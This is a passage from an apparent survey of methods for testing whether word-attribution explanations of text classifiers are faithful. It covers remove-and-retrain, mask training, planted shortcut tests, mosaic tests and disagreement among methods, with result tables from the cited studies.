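*ROAR*, short for "remove and retrain", makes the damaged texts familiar by training new models on them. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced it, and later researchers adapted it to text:

1. Train a classifier and compute attribution scores for every text in the training and test sets.
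2. Replace the top 10 percent of tokens in each text with mask tokens.
3. Train a new classifier on the masked training texts and measure its accuracy on the masked test texts.
4. Repeat with 20 to 90 percent of the tokens, and again with tokens chosen at random.

If accuracy falls faster than it does with random removal, the ranking has identified informative words. But a ranking may still be right when accuracy doesn't fall faster. Suppose a diabetes classifier depends on "metformin", and notes that mention metformin usually mention insulin too. A faithful method ranks "metformin" first, but a classifier retrained without that word learns to use "insulin" instead. Accuracy holds up, so the faithful ranking wrongly appears uninformative.

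*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) introduces Recursive ROAR to handle words that carry the same information. After each 10 percent of words is masked, the classifier is retrained and importance scores are recomputed, so a word such as "insulin" can rise to the top of the ranking and be masked in the next round. In an artificial task with four interchangeable informative features out of 16, the recursive version matched the ideal order of removal, while ordinary ROAR did worse. On real hospital notes labelled for diabetes, masking words by gradient score reduced performance more than random masking only in the recursive version.

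The table gives their results for RoBERTa. Each figure is the area between the random curve and the method's curve, as a percentage of what that area would be if accuracy fell to its lowest level immediately. A figure of zero means the method did no better than random.

| Task | Gradient | Input times gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full film reviews | 25 | 17 | 35 |
| Sentence inference | 51 | 41 | 57 |
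| Diabetes notes | 58 | 53 | 26 |
| Anaemia notes | 18 | 9 | 13 |
| Artificial questions that need three facts | 34 | 22 | −28 |

No method did best on every task. The figures for hospital notes are also imprecise. On diabetes, the 95 percent interval runs from 38 to 72 for the gradient and from 1 to 38 for integrated gradients.

Retraining takes a lot of computation. With nine levels of removal and five repetitions, each explanation method needs 45 training runs. The recursive version also needs new attribution scores for the whole dataset in every round, which Madsen and colleagues consider infeasible for SHAP.

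The pattern of masks can also reveal the correct label. Suppose a method ranks "and" as evidence for positive reviews but not for negative ones. After the first round of masking, "and" remains only in negative reviews, so the new classifier can use it to identify them, and accuracy may rise. Madsen and colleagues saw a small such rise on the three-fact questions. They argue that these leaks can make a method look less faithful than it is, but not more faithful. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023; 2026 workshop version) reports another distortion, a persistent bias related to how blurred an attribution map is.

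Even a perfect retraining test would not measure the deployed model. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that Recursive ROAR evaluates an architecture on a task rather than a particular trained model. In the invented pneumonia case, the explanation that highlights the form header is correct for the hospital's classifier. If the engineers remove the header from all the notes and retrain, the new classifier can learn from "crackles" and "fever" instead. Its accuracy may hardly fall, and the test would count that against the explanation even though it is correct. The recursive version would then test explanations of the new classifier, which the hospital doesn't use.

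### Training the deployed model on masked text

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar include masking in the original fine-tuning, so that an organisation can test the same model it deploys. They leave half of each training batch untouched. For every text in the other half, they draw a masking rate between 0 and 100 percent and mask that share of the tokens at random. They also use each validation text twice, once intact and once masked.

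Training on randomly masked texts did not reduce performance on complete texts across 16 datasets, though it took up to about twice as many passes through the data. With all tokens masked, the models trained this way did about as well as always guessing the most common class. Because masks that follow an explanation differ from random ones, Madsen and colleagues also ran a statistical test comparing the model's internal values on masked test texts with those on randomly masked validation texts. Only the mask-trained models consistently passed. A pass means the test found no evidence that the masked test texts were unusual for the model, but it does not prove that they weren't.

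The deletion test masks the highest-scoring 10 percent of tokens, recomputes the scores, masks another 10 percent, and continues until every token is masked. The table shows how many points, on average, performance on film sentences fell below the random curve. Scores "with sign" distinguish words that support the class from words that oppose it.

| Method | Size of score only | With sign |
|---|---|---|
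| Input times gradient | 7.1 | −3.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 13.7 | 31.8 |
| Occlusion | 16.6 | 51.6 |

Occlusion's lead is small when the sign of the scores is ignored. Part of its advantage also comes from its similarity to the deletion test, since both mask parts of the input and measure how the model's output changes. A beam search for the most damaging masking order reached 56.4.

However, developers must choose mask training before they deploy the model. If they apply it to an existing classifier just for the test, they are again measuring a different model. Mask training may also change what the model relies on, since relying on several words helps it classify text when some are missing.

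Hase and colleagues tried a similar procedure, adding a copy of each training text with only 5 to 50 percent of its tokens visible. Accuracy rose by as much as 22.9 points on texts with tokens removed, but fell by an average of 0.7 points on complete texts over six datasets. The differences between removal operations almost disappeared.

The training also changed the deletion scores, and the table gives comprehensiveness before and after training. The last column gives the result of a local search that swaps words in and out of the rationale and keeps the swaps that improve the score, so it roughly indicates the best achievable score.

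| Task | Integrated gradients | LIME | Local search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence inference | 0.34 → 0.43 | 0.82 → 0.75 | 0.88 → 0.86 |
| Yes/no questions | 0.17 → 0.12 | 0.52 → 0.36 | 0.73 → 0.48 |
| Clinical trial articles | 0.27 → 0.21 | 0.48 → 0.34 | 0.56 → 0.39 |
| Fact checking | 0.18 → 0.14 | 0.34 → 0.22 | 0.38 → 0.24 |
| Questions about several sentences | 0.16 → 0.12 | 0.40 → 0.29 | 0.40 → 0.27 |

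Hase and colleagues take the drops as evidence that strange inputs inflate the scores of ordinary models. But this compares two models, so the possible range of scores may have changed too, and the last column suggests it did. LIME reached 71 percent of the search's score before the training and 76 percent after it on yes/no questions, and 90 and 92 percent on fact checking. LIME also stayed ahead of integrated gradients on all five tasks. Unfamiliar inputs therefore seem to distort the level of the scores more than they distort large differences between methods.

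The sufficiency results support the criticism of ordinary models more directly. For sentence inference, Hase and colleagues tried up to 1,000 random rationales per text and kept the best. Average sufficiency was 0.15 on the mask-trained models and −0.02 on the ordinary ones. The negative value means that the ordinary models were, on average, slightly more confident when given a few scattered words than when given the complete text.

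### Making smaller changes

Two other approaches keep the altered text closer to the original. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) perturbs each token according to its attribution score. If a token scores 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, soft sufficiency keeps about 80 percent of the numbers in its embedding and sets the rest to zero, while soft comprehensiveness keeps about 20 percent. These tests need no rule about rationale length, and they use the sizes of the scores as well as their order.

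*Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) reports that the soft scores are more robust than the ordinary ones, and divides them by the score of a random ranking, so that values above 1 are better than chance. But an embedding with a fifth of its numbers missing matches no word's embedding, so the input is still unlike the training data. The soft scores also no longer measure the effect of removing a particular word. Two explanation methods that rank words identically can get different soft scores because one spreads its importance scores more evenly and so perturbs the text differently.

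*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes a copy of the classifier on texts with up to 10 percent of the input randomly removed. It then tests a rationale by removing a random half of its tokens, but never more than 10 percent of the text, and averaging the change in accuracy over 50 draws. For a 200-token message with a 60-token rationale, half would be 30 tokens, but the limit reduces this to 20. The same fine-tuned copy is used for all explanation methods, so F-Fidelity takes much less compute than ROAR, but the copy is still not the deployed model.

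Removing only part of a rationale can also give a correct rationale a low score when the evidence is redundant. In the fraud message where either "suspended" or "verify" is enough, a correct rationale contains both words. Each draw removes only one of them, so the classifier still flags the message and the rationale scores zero.

To check F-Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to a reasonable set of attribution scores, which gave them six explanations in a known order of quality. A good test should recover that order. When the top-ranked pixels were removed first on one set of images, the ordinary deletion test and ROAR both ranked the explanations almost backwards. Their correlations were 0.81 and 0.99, where −1 is perfect, compared with −0.60 for F-Fidelity.

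On text, the ordinary test did nearly as well as F-Fidelity. With a small transformer that classifies sentences about films, the correlations were −0.94 for the ordinary test and −1.00 for F-Fidelity. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the robustness of text models and recommend the ordinary test for them because it is simpler. Setting 10 percent of the input to zero cut an image classifier's accuracy from 73 to 42 percent, but cut the small transformer's only from 81 to 73 percent.

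This is encouraging for deletion tests on text, but the text models were recurrent networks and transformers with two or four layers, much smaller than BERT. It is also easier to tell a method from a noisier version of itself than to tell two good methods apart. When two methods score close together on an ordinary classifier, repeating the test with another removal operation is an easy way to check whether their ranking depends on how the words were removed.

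### When the domain changes

A text can also differ from the training data before any words are deleted, for example when a hospital applies its classifier to another hospital's notes or when fraudsters change their wording. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, expected explanations to become less faithful on such texts, as predictions become less accurate.

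They fine-tuned BERT on each of six review datasets, split into two groups of three, and tested each model on its own dataset and the other two in its group. One group contained film review sentences, full film reviews and Yelp reviews. The other contained Amazon reviews of digital music, pantry goods and musical instruments. The five attribution methods were attention, attention times gradient, input times gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT.

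Like Li and colleagues, they scaled both scores by the fall in probability when all the text is removed, and reversed sufficiency so that higher is better for both.

Many scores rose outside the training domain, and so did the scores of random rankings. The table gives normalised comprehensiveness for some of the combinations, with the margin over a random ranking in brackets.

| Trained on | Tested on | Random | DeepLIFT | Attention times gradient |
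|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Yelp | 0.12 | 0.16 (0.04) | 0.20 (0.08) |
| Yelp | Film sentences | 0.17 | 0.21 (0.04) | 0.24 (0.07) |
| Yelp | Full film reviews | 0.19 | 0.23 (0.04) | 0.34 (0.15) |
| Film sentences | Film sentences | 0.19 | 0.25 (0.06) | 0.39 (0.20) |
| Film sentences | Full film reviews | 0.23 | 0.27 (0.04) | 0.54 (0.31) |
| Instruments | Instruments | 0.26 | 0.29 (0.03) | 0.52 (0.26) |
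| Instruments | Pantry goods | 0.27 | 0.25 (−0.02) | 0.51 (0.24) |

For the Yelp model, DeepLIFT's score rose from 0.16 to 0.23 on full film reviews, but its lead over the random ranking stayed at 0.04. For the film-sentence model, DeepLIFT's score also rose, but its lead shrank. On pantry goods, DeepLIFT did worse than the random ranking. Attention times gradient beat the random ranking and the other four methods in every combination.

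Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend trusting a method in a new domain only if it beats a random ranking there, and they treat a larger lead as a sign of greater faithfulness. The recommendation is sound and easy to apply. The size of the lead needs more careful interpretation, because it also depends on the length of the texts and on how the model spreads its reliance over words. For example, the lead of attention times gradient rises from 0.20 on film sentences to 0.31 on full reviews, perhaps partly because the reviews are longer.

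All six datasets contain reviews labelled by sentiment, so the changes of domain were fairly mild. The F1 score of the model trained on film sentences fell only from 90.1 to 84.3 on full reviews, although that of the model trained on instrument reviews fell from 71.5 to 61.3 on digital music reviews. Mask training wouldn't solve this problem, since it gets the model used to gaps but not to new vocabulary. Chrysostomou and Aletras left ROAR out of their comparison because retraining on the new domain would remove the mismatch they were studying.

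## Tests with a known answer and tests of consistency

When an explanation scores badly on a deletion test, the cause may be the explanation, the classifier or the damaged text. Some researchers avoid this ambiguity by building cases where they already know which words the classifier uses. Others change the model or the text in a known way and check whether the explanations change as they should.

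*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) points out that a "known answer" can mean either the features that determine the label in the data or the features that influence the model's prediction. Faithfulness concerns only the latter. A classifier may ignore a word that predicts the label perfectly, so researchers who plant such a word have to check that the model learned to use it.

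### Planted shortcuts

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, set out a procedure for planting and checking a shortcut:

1. Copy some texts from an ordinary dataset, insert marker tokens at random places, and let the markers alone decide the label. Adding these copies makes the dataset 20 percent larger.
2. Train one classifier on the enlarged dataset and another of the same design on the original.
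3. Test both on texts that all contain the shortcut. The first should get nearly everything right, and the second should do no better than guessing.
4. Explain the first classifier's predictions and count how many of the top-ranked tokens are markers.

"Will You Find These Shortcuts?" describes three kinds of shortcut planted in the training data. In the single-token version, "#0" indicates one class and "#1" the other. In the token-in-context version, these markers determine the class only if a third special token is also present. In the ordered-pair version, both markers appear and their order determines the class. The last two versions imitate a known fault in film review classifiers, which learn to rely on phrases such as "3 out of 10", although "3" alone doesn't indicate the reviewer's opinion.

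The BERT models trained with shortcuts got at least 99.7 percent of the shortcut texts right, and those trained on the original data got 50 percent. For the BERT models, the table shows the fraction of top-ranked tokens that were markers, where 1 is a perfect score. It counts the top token for single-token shortcuts and the top two for the others.

| Method | Film sentences: single | Film sentences: context | Film sentences: ordered | Full reviews: single | Full reviews: context | Full reviews: ordered |
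|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Input times gradient | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients, mask baseline | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Integrated gradients, padding baseline | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| LIME, 100 masks | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
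| LIME, 3,000 masks | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

The first two rows use the same gradients and differ only in how they reduce each token's several hundred values to one number. Taking the norm finds almost every marker, whereas taking the mean, which lets positive and negative values cancel, finds fewer than half. On a third dataset, of Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not, finding all the markers required reading one or two tokens down the norm ranking on average, compared with at least 43 down the mean ranking.

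For integrated gradients, the choice of baseline mattered far more than raising the number of steps from 100 to 1,000. LIME improved a good deal when the number of masks rose from 100 to 1,000, but increasing it further to 3,000 helped little.

These rankings don't carry over to other models. On a recurrent network, input times gradient found all the single-token markers, but only 35 percent of the markers for the token-in-context shortcut in full reviews. The gradient norm found only about half the markers in the two-token shortcuts. Developers therefore have to repeat the test on the architecture they use, with more than one kind of shortcut. Bastings and colleagues trained each model only once, so small differences in the table may be noise.

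A method that fails this test has ranked something else above a token known to decide the prediction, which is strong evidence against using it in that configuration to look for shortcuts. A method that passes can find a decisive word, but the sizes or signs of its scores may still be wrong. The gradient norm, for example, passes even though it doesn't indicate whether a word supports or opposes the class.

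Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, also modified datasets so that they knew the correct attributions, and found deficiencies in saliency maps, rationales and attention. Known answers can also help grade the faithfulness measures themselves, by showing how often a measure ranks a better explanation above a random one. This is called the measure's diagnosticity.

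One objection to planting a shortcut is that it is much simpler than real evidence. Bastings and colleagues used markers that were new vocabulary items with no other meaning, and these markers completely determined the label. In a real hospital note, the evidence may be spread over a dozen ordinary words.

Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) provide some evidence for this objection in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*. They fine-tuned 200 models per task, changing only the random seed, and explained the predictions with relevance propagation. When ten-word sentences contained "John" in one class and "James" in the other, the explanations were almost identical across models and highlighted only the name. They then replaced "James" with random words, so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class. For that class, the average correlation between one model's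 explanation and the mean of the others fell to about 0.7. A heat map can't highlight a missing word, but a prediction of "no pneumonia" may depend on a word being absent.

Passing is therefore a minimum requirement, and the test barely measures how a method handles scattered evidence. But some real faults resemble planted shortcuts, such as the form header in the invented pneumonia classifier. A method that can't find a planted marker is a poor choice for finding such a header.

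Grammar can provide a more natural test. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* uses real sentences in which a language model has to choose between two forms of a verb, and checks whether the scores fall on the verb's subject. The drawback is that the expected answer comes from grammar, not from how the model chose the verb. In "these reports show", a model could get the number right from "these" rather than from the subject, "reports".

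### Sentences from different classes

In *TextFocus*, Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues (2024) avoid artificial tokens by joining sentences from different classes into one text, which they call a mosaic. They then ask for an explanation of one class. Positive scores should fall in that class's sentences and negative scores in the others. Wang and colleagues used a similar test on their B-cos models.

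The TextFocus score is the share of the total attribution that has the right sign for its sentence. Suppose a mosaic joins "A superb cast" and "The plot drags", and a method explains the positive class. Its positive and negative scores total 0.6 and −0.1 in the first sentence, and 0.1 and −0.4 in the second. The attribution with the right sign is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 out of a total of 1.2, so the score is 0.83. Random attributions score about 0.5. The full formula also divides each sentence's totals by its length, so that long sentences don't dominate.

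Mariotti and colleagues tested six methods on DistilBERT models. Each mosaic contained four film sentences, two full film reviews, or four tweets each labelled with one of six emotions. The researchers used only texts that the model classified correctly.

| Method | Film sentences | Full reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.918 | 0.830 | 0.943 |
| LIME | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.845 |
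| Gradient, input times gradient, DeepLIFT, Gradient SHAP | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

Gradient SHAP averages gradients at random points between a baseline and a noisy copy of the text.

The plain gradient scored no better than chance here, although it did best at finding planted shortcuts in BERT. This is partly because Mariotti and colleagues averaged the gradient values, a method that also did badly in the shortcut test. Using the norm instead wouldn't have helped on the film datasets. With two classes, the probabilities are p and 1 − p, so their gradients have the same norm and produce the same heat map for both classes. If 70 percent of the heat map falls on the positive sentences, the score is 0.7 for the positive class and 0.3 for the negative one, which average 0.5.

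As a check, Mariotti and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a randomly initialised model, and the average score fell from 0.91 to 0.51. They also built mosaics from copies of one sentence. Its words ranked in nearly the same order in every copy, so position within the mosaic had little effect.

A high score shows that a method places its evidence in the right sentences, but not that it picks the right words within them. Highlighting only the commas in the correct sentences would score 1. A low score is harder to interpret because the assumption behind the test can fail. A favourable review may criticise the ending, and a mosaic may be an unusual input for a classifier trained on single reviews. Here, integrated gradients and LIME did well on the same mosaics, so the other four methods or their settings are the more likely cause of the low scores.

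### Preferences for words and positions

A method may also tend to favour certain words or positions whatever the classifier does. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, looked for such preferences. They generated 20-token sequences with random labels, so there was nothing to learn, and fine-tuned BERT and ModernBERT on 8,000 of them at a time. One dataset mixed "table", "the" and full stops, another contained only full stops and commas, and the third contained different punctuation marks in random order. As intended, the classifiers did no better than chance.

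Kamp and colleagues recorded which token each of six methods ranked first in each of 1,000 test sequences, and combined the results from ten training runs. If a method has no preference, its top tokens should be spread evenly over the 20 positions and over the available words. The table gives the distance from an even spread, averaged over the three datasets, on a scale from 0 (no preference) to 1.

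| Method | Position, BERT | Position, ModernBERT | Word, BERT | Word, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Input times gradient | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients times input | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| LIME | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

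The plain gradient had the strongest position preference on both models. It heavily favoured the first token for ModernBERT on full stops and commas. In the same test, integrated gradients were more even across positions but favoured full stops over commas. BERT's position preferences were mostly for the end of the text. ModernBERT, the newer model, usually had weaker position preferences than BERT but stronger word preferences.

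In the pneumonia example, the form header comes first, so a method that favours opening tokens might highlight the header even if the classifier did not use it. In the shortcut test, however, the gradient norm found markers placed at random positions almost every time. Position preferences may therefore matter most when the classifier has no strong cue.

Kamp and colleagues also checked whether comprehensiveness and sufficiency would identify the plain gradient as faulty. Neither did on the punctuation dataset, where both scores were close to zero for every method, between −0.07 and 0.01. This is expected because deletion scores depend on the classifier, and a model that has learned nothing gives nearly the same probability whichever token is removed.

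It is less certain that the preferences come from the methods. Training on random labels can still leave a model slightly more sensitive to some positions than others, and a faithful method would reflect that. Kamp and colleagues point out that the methods disagree about the same model, so the model can't be the only source of the preferences. But a gradient and a Shapley value measure different things, so they can disagree somewhat without either being wrong.

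They also tried natural text. They took groups of three sentences that either all described causes or all did not, and joined each group in all six possible orders. These classifiers had F1 scores above 0.98. The preferences for particular positions were much weaker, with BERT's explanations leaning slightly towards the last sentence.

### Retraining and randomising the model

Two consistency tests change the model and keep the text the same. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) applied both to four pretrained encoders (BERT, RoBERTa and their compressed versions) on financial news headlines, single sentences from film reviews, full film reviews and short biographies.

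The retraining test fine-tunes the same encoder twice, with different random starting values in the classification layers. The two models gave the same prediction for 88 to 98 percent of texts, and the test compares their explanations on those texts. The randomisation test compares a trained model's explanations with those of a copy whose classification layers have been reset to random values. The reset destroys what those layers learned, so explanations should change much more than they do after retraining.

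The study measured agreement by taking the top 25 percent of tokens from each explanation and dividing the number of shared tokens by the number that appear in either set. For one film sentence, both sets had six tokens and shared only "at" and "yarn", so the agreement was 2 out of 10, or 20 percent. Two random rankings of a long text would have an agreement of about 14 percent. The table shows averages over all encoders and datasets.

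| Method | Trained and retrained | Trained and randomised |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 68 | 69 |
| SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies | 67 | 64 |
| Integrated gradients | 56 | 50 |
| KernelSHAP | 65 | 29 |

Only KernelSHAP's explanations differed clearly between the randomised model and the retrained one. A reader could hardly tell from the plain gradient's top tokens whether the classification layers had been trained.

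This failure is less serious than it looks, because the test left the encoder unchanged, which does most of the computation. The gradient scores were also norms, which ignore the direction of an effect. They may mainly measure how strongly each token affects the encoder's output, and that is the same in both models. Still, the result shows that such scores reveal little about what the classification layers learned. Passing the test is weak evidence of faithfulness, since an unfaithful method could also give different explanations for different models.

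The study also found that all the methods usually beat a random ranking in deletion tests on the randomised models. On film sentences with BERT, the prediction changed after 26 percent of tokens were removed in KernelSHAP's order, compared with 49 percent in random order. The study counts this as a failure, but a faithful method should find the tokens that change a classifier's output even when the classifier is randomised. The finding is better read as a warning that beating a random ranking doesn't show that an explanation reflects anything learned from the labels.

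Retraining can change explanations even more than these averages suggest. In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French encoder, with 200 different random seeds to separate news from opinion articles. The models' accuracy ranged from 93.1 to 96.6 percent. For two short news texts that the models classified the same way, relevance scores from different models had correlations of only 0.15 and 0.39. For another article, the explanations from two models emphasised punctuation and conjunctions, while those from a third emphasised "parties", "government" and "the European Union".

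Low agreement between the explanations of retrained models doesn't prove that the method is unfaithful, because the models may rely on different words. Implementation invariance doesn't require the explanations to match, since the models' outputs are not identical for every input. A method that always highlighted the first token would produce perfect agreement, so high agreement doesn't prove that a method is faithful either.

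Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, showed that even a single model can make the same prediction from different words. They used a select-then-predict model, which shows which words reach the classifier, and searched for small edits, mostly synonyms, that kept the predicted label but changed the selected words as much as possible. With 10 percent of the words edited, 31.8 percent of film sentences had a version in which the model selected entirely different words. With 20 percent edited, 50.5 percent did. An ordinary classifier may be more stable than this one, but the experiment undermines tests that assume near-identical texts with the same predicted label must have the same explanation.

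Variation between training runs still matters to users. Bogaert and colleagues imagine an automated court judgment with many different explanations and no basis for choosing among them. A hospital that retrains its medical coding model could get different highlights for the same note and code. Each explanation may be faithful to its own model, but none could be presented as the only reason the text supports.

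### Small edits that flip the prediction

In *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, Manna and Sett (2024) searched for small edits to a text that made the classifier predict a different class. They expected a faithful explanation to change when the prediction did, a property they call adversarial sensitivity. The edits swapped words for near-synonyms, altered characters, or changed names, places or numbers. Manna and Sett kept only edits after which the model gave the new class a probability above 70 percent. The synonym edits reduced BERT's accuracy on film sentences from 92 to 11 percent.

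They compare the explanations before and after the edit with a version of Kendall's τ that can handle texts with different tokens:

distance = 1 − (τ + 1)/2

The distance is 0 if the ranking stays the same, 0.5 if the two rankings are unrelated, and 1 if the order reverses. The table gives the average distance for BERT after synonym edits.

| Method | Film sentences | News topics | Hate speech in tweets |
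|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients times input | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Input times gradient | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Plain gradient | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.16 |

The plain gradient was the least sensitive for all three types of edit, and a distance of 0.17 means its ranking hardly changed. Manna and Sett regard sensitivity as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

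A faithful explanation may not even need to pass this test. Suppose a linear classifier gives "superb" a contribution of 0.5 to the positive class, "good" 0.3 and "weak" −0.6. The total is 0.2, so the prediction is positive. Replacing "good" with "decent", which contributes 0.05, lowers the total to −0.05 and makes the prediction negative. The contributions of "superb" and "weak" don't change, and the three contributions to the positive class stay in the same order. The distance between the correct explanations of that class before and after the replacement is therefore 0, which fails the test.

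If the method explains the predicted class each time, as Manna and Sett's definition implies, every sign flips when the prediction does. The ranking changes from "superb", "good", "weak" to "weak", "decent", "superb", which gives a distance of 1. Signed methods can therefore pass merely because the label changed. The plain gradient would not benefit in this way if the software used only the size of its values, which would explain its low scores. The news results are consistent with this. With four classes, a change of label doesn't simply reverse the signs, and every method except the plain gradient scored lower on news than on film sentences. Explaining the same class before and after the edit would remove the effect.

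## Why methods and metrics disagree

Two explanation methods applied to the same prediction often rank its words differently. A developer might compare the explanations using faithfulness metrics, which are numerical tests such as comprehensiveness, but different metrics also rank the explanations differently. Some of the disagreement comes from noise and poor approximations. Extra computation can't remove the rest, because the methods and metrics measure different things.

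### How much explanations of one prediction differ

After Jain and Wallace used low agreement with gradients as evidence against attention weights, other researchers began to treat agreement with established methods as a sign of faithfulness. In *Order in the Court* (2021), Neely, Schouten and colleagues checked whether the established methods agree with each other. They explained 500 texts from each of five datasets and used Kendall's τ to compare the complete word rankings. The average τ was 0.43 on a BiLSTM but only 0.11 on DistilBERT, excluding attention and pairs of a method with its own SHAP variant. Deep SHAP is a variant of DeepLIFT, and Gradient SHAP is a variant of integrated gradients. The table shows the results for film sentences.

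| Pair of methods | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.87 | 0.05 |
| LIME and integrated gradients | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| LIME and DeepLIFT | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| Integrated gradients and Gradient SHAP | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Gradient SHAP and Deep SHAP | 0.81 | 0.04 |

Neely and colleagues concluded that researchers should stop judging explanation methods by how closely they agree with each other. A ranking of tokens by importance captures only a small part of a model's behaviour, so several different rankings may be equally faithful.

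Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, argue that a trained model has only one true ranking of words by importance for each decision, so if two methods disagree, at least one is unfaithful. They also think Kendall's τ exaggerates the disagreement. In their example, "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great", one method scores the first six words from 0.01 up to 0.06 and another scores them from 0.06 down to 0.01. Both give "great" by far the highest score. Kendall's τ is −0.43 because the order of the six unimportant words is reversed, but Pearson's r, which compares the sizes of the scores, is 0.99. However, one very high score can keep Pearson's r high even when the methods disagree about all the other words.

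Four gradient-based methods for explaining DistilBERT's classifications of film sentences had an average agreement of 0.15 by Kendall's τ and 0.28 by Pearson's r. Jukić and colleagues raised these figures to 0.33 and 0.60 by adding a training penalty that keeps each token's final representation close to its original embedding. The F1 score fell by only 0.01. However, the penalty produces a different model, so the higher agreement doesn't show that the original model's explanations were wrong.

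They also found less agreement on texts that the model learned easily than on ambiguous ones (on film sentences, Pearson's r was 0.24 against 0.36). They suggest that an easy text contains so much evidence for its class that small changes barely affect the prediction. This is the saturation problem again, in which the gradients for all the important words can be close to zero, making the ranking of those words unreliable.

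Disagreement is also common in practice. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of them, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Most cared about which features ranked highest, their order and their signs. Nearly all said that scores weren't comparable between methods.

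Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement is the share that also have the same position in both. Two more measures also require matching signs, and the last two compare the order of features that the user selects. On news sentences classified by a recurrent network, with k set to 11, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Rank agreement is a strict test, since two random rankings of a 44-word text would score about 0.02. Feature agreement between the gradient and input times gradient was 0.61, while random rankings would score 0.25.

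In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed participants conflicting explanations of a prediction about reoffending and asked which they would rely on. In 86 percent of responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

### Rankings that change with the test

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, scored explanation methods on five properties. One was faithfulness, which they measured by masking the top-ranked words in steps of 10 percent and recording how far the model's performance fell. The others were agreement with words people had marked, how well the explanation's scores predict the model's confidence, and two kinds of consistency. The table gives the average over all five properties for BERT (higher is better).

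| Method | Sentence inference | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| LIME | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Gradient, norm | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Input times gradient, norm | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Input times gradient, mean | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Shapley values, sampled | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| Occlusion | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.56 |

A different method ranks first on each dataset. Results also depend on the model. With a recurrent network on film reviews, LIME scored 0.23, below the 0.34 of a random ranking. Averaging across properties hides the fact that gradient methods did best on faithfulness, while sampled Shapley values, LIME and occlusion best predicted the model's confidence. The average also includes agreement with people, so a method can move up the ranking by being more plausible, without being more faithful.

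Atanasova and colleagues' faithfulness result conflicts with that of DeYoung and colleagues, who found on the same sentence-inference data that LIME's comprehensiveness score was more than twice the gradient's. Both teams used BERT-based classifiers, but DeYoung and colleagues removed at most half the words and measured predicted probability, whereas Atanasova and colleagues masked as many as all of them and measured task performance. The teams may also have reduced the gradients to one number per word in different ways, and the table shows that this choice matters a great deal.

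More recent results also depend on the test. In 2025, Han and colleagues reported Contrast-CAT's lead over the second-best method on two metrics, AOPC and log-odds, which measures the change in the model's output on a logarithmic scale. When they removed the top-ranked words first, Contrast-CAT's score was 1.30 times the second-best on AOPC and 2.25 times on log-odds. When they removed the lowest-ranked words first, the ratios were 1.34 and 1.03. Contrast-CAT came first each time, but someone who saw only one of these figures could conclude that it was far ahead or barely ahead, depending on the figure. The ratios for AOPC and log-odds aren't directly comparable because they use different scales.

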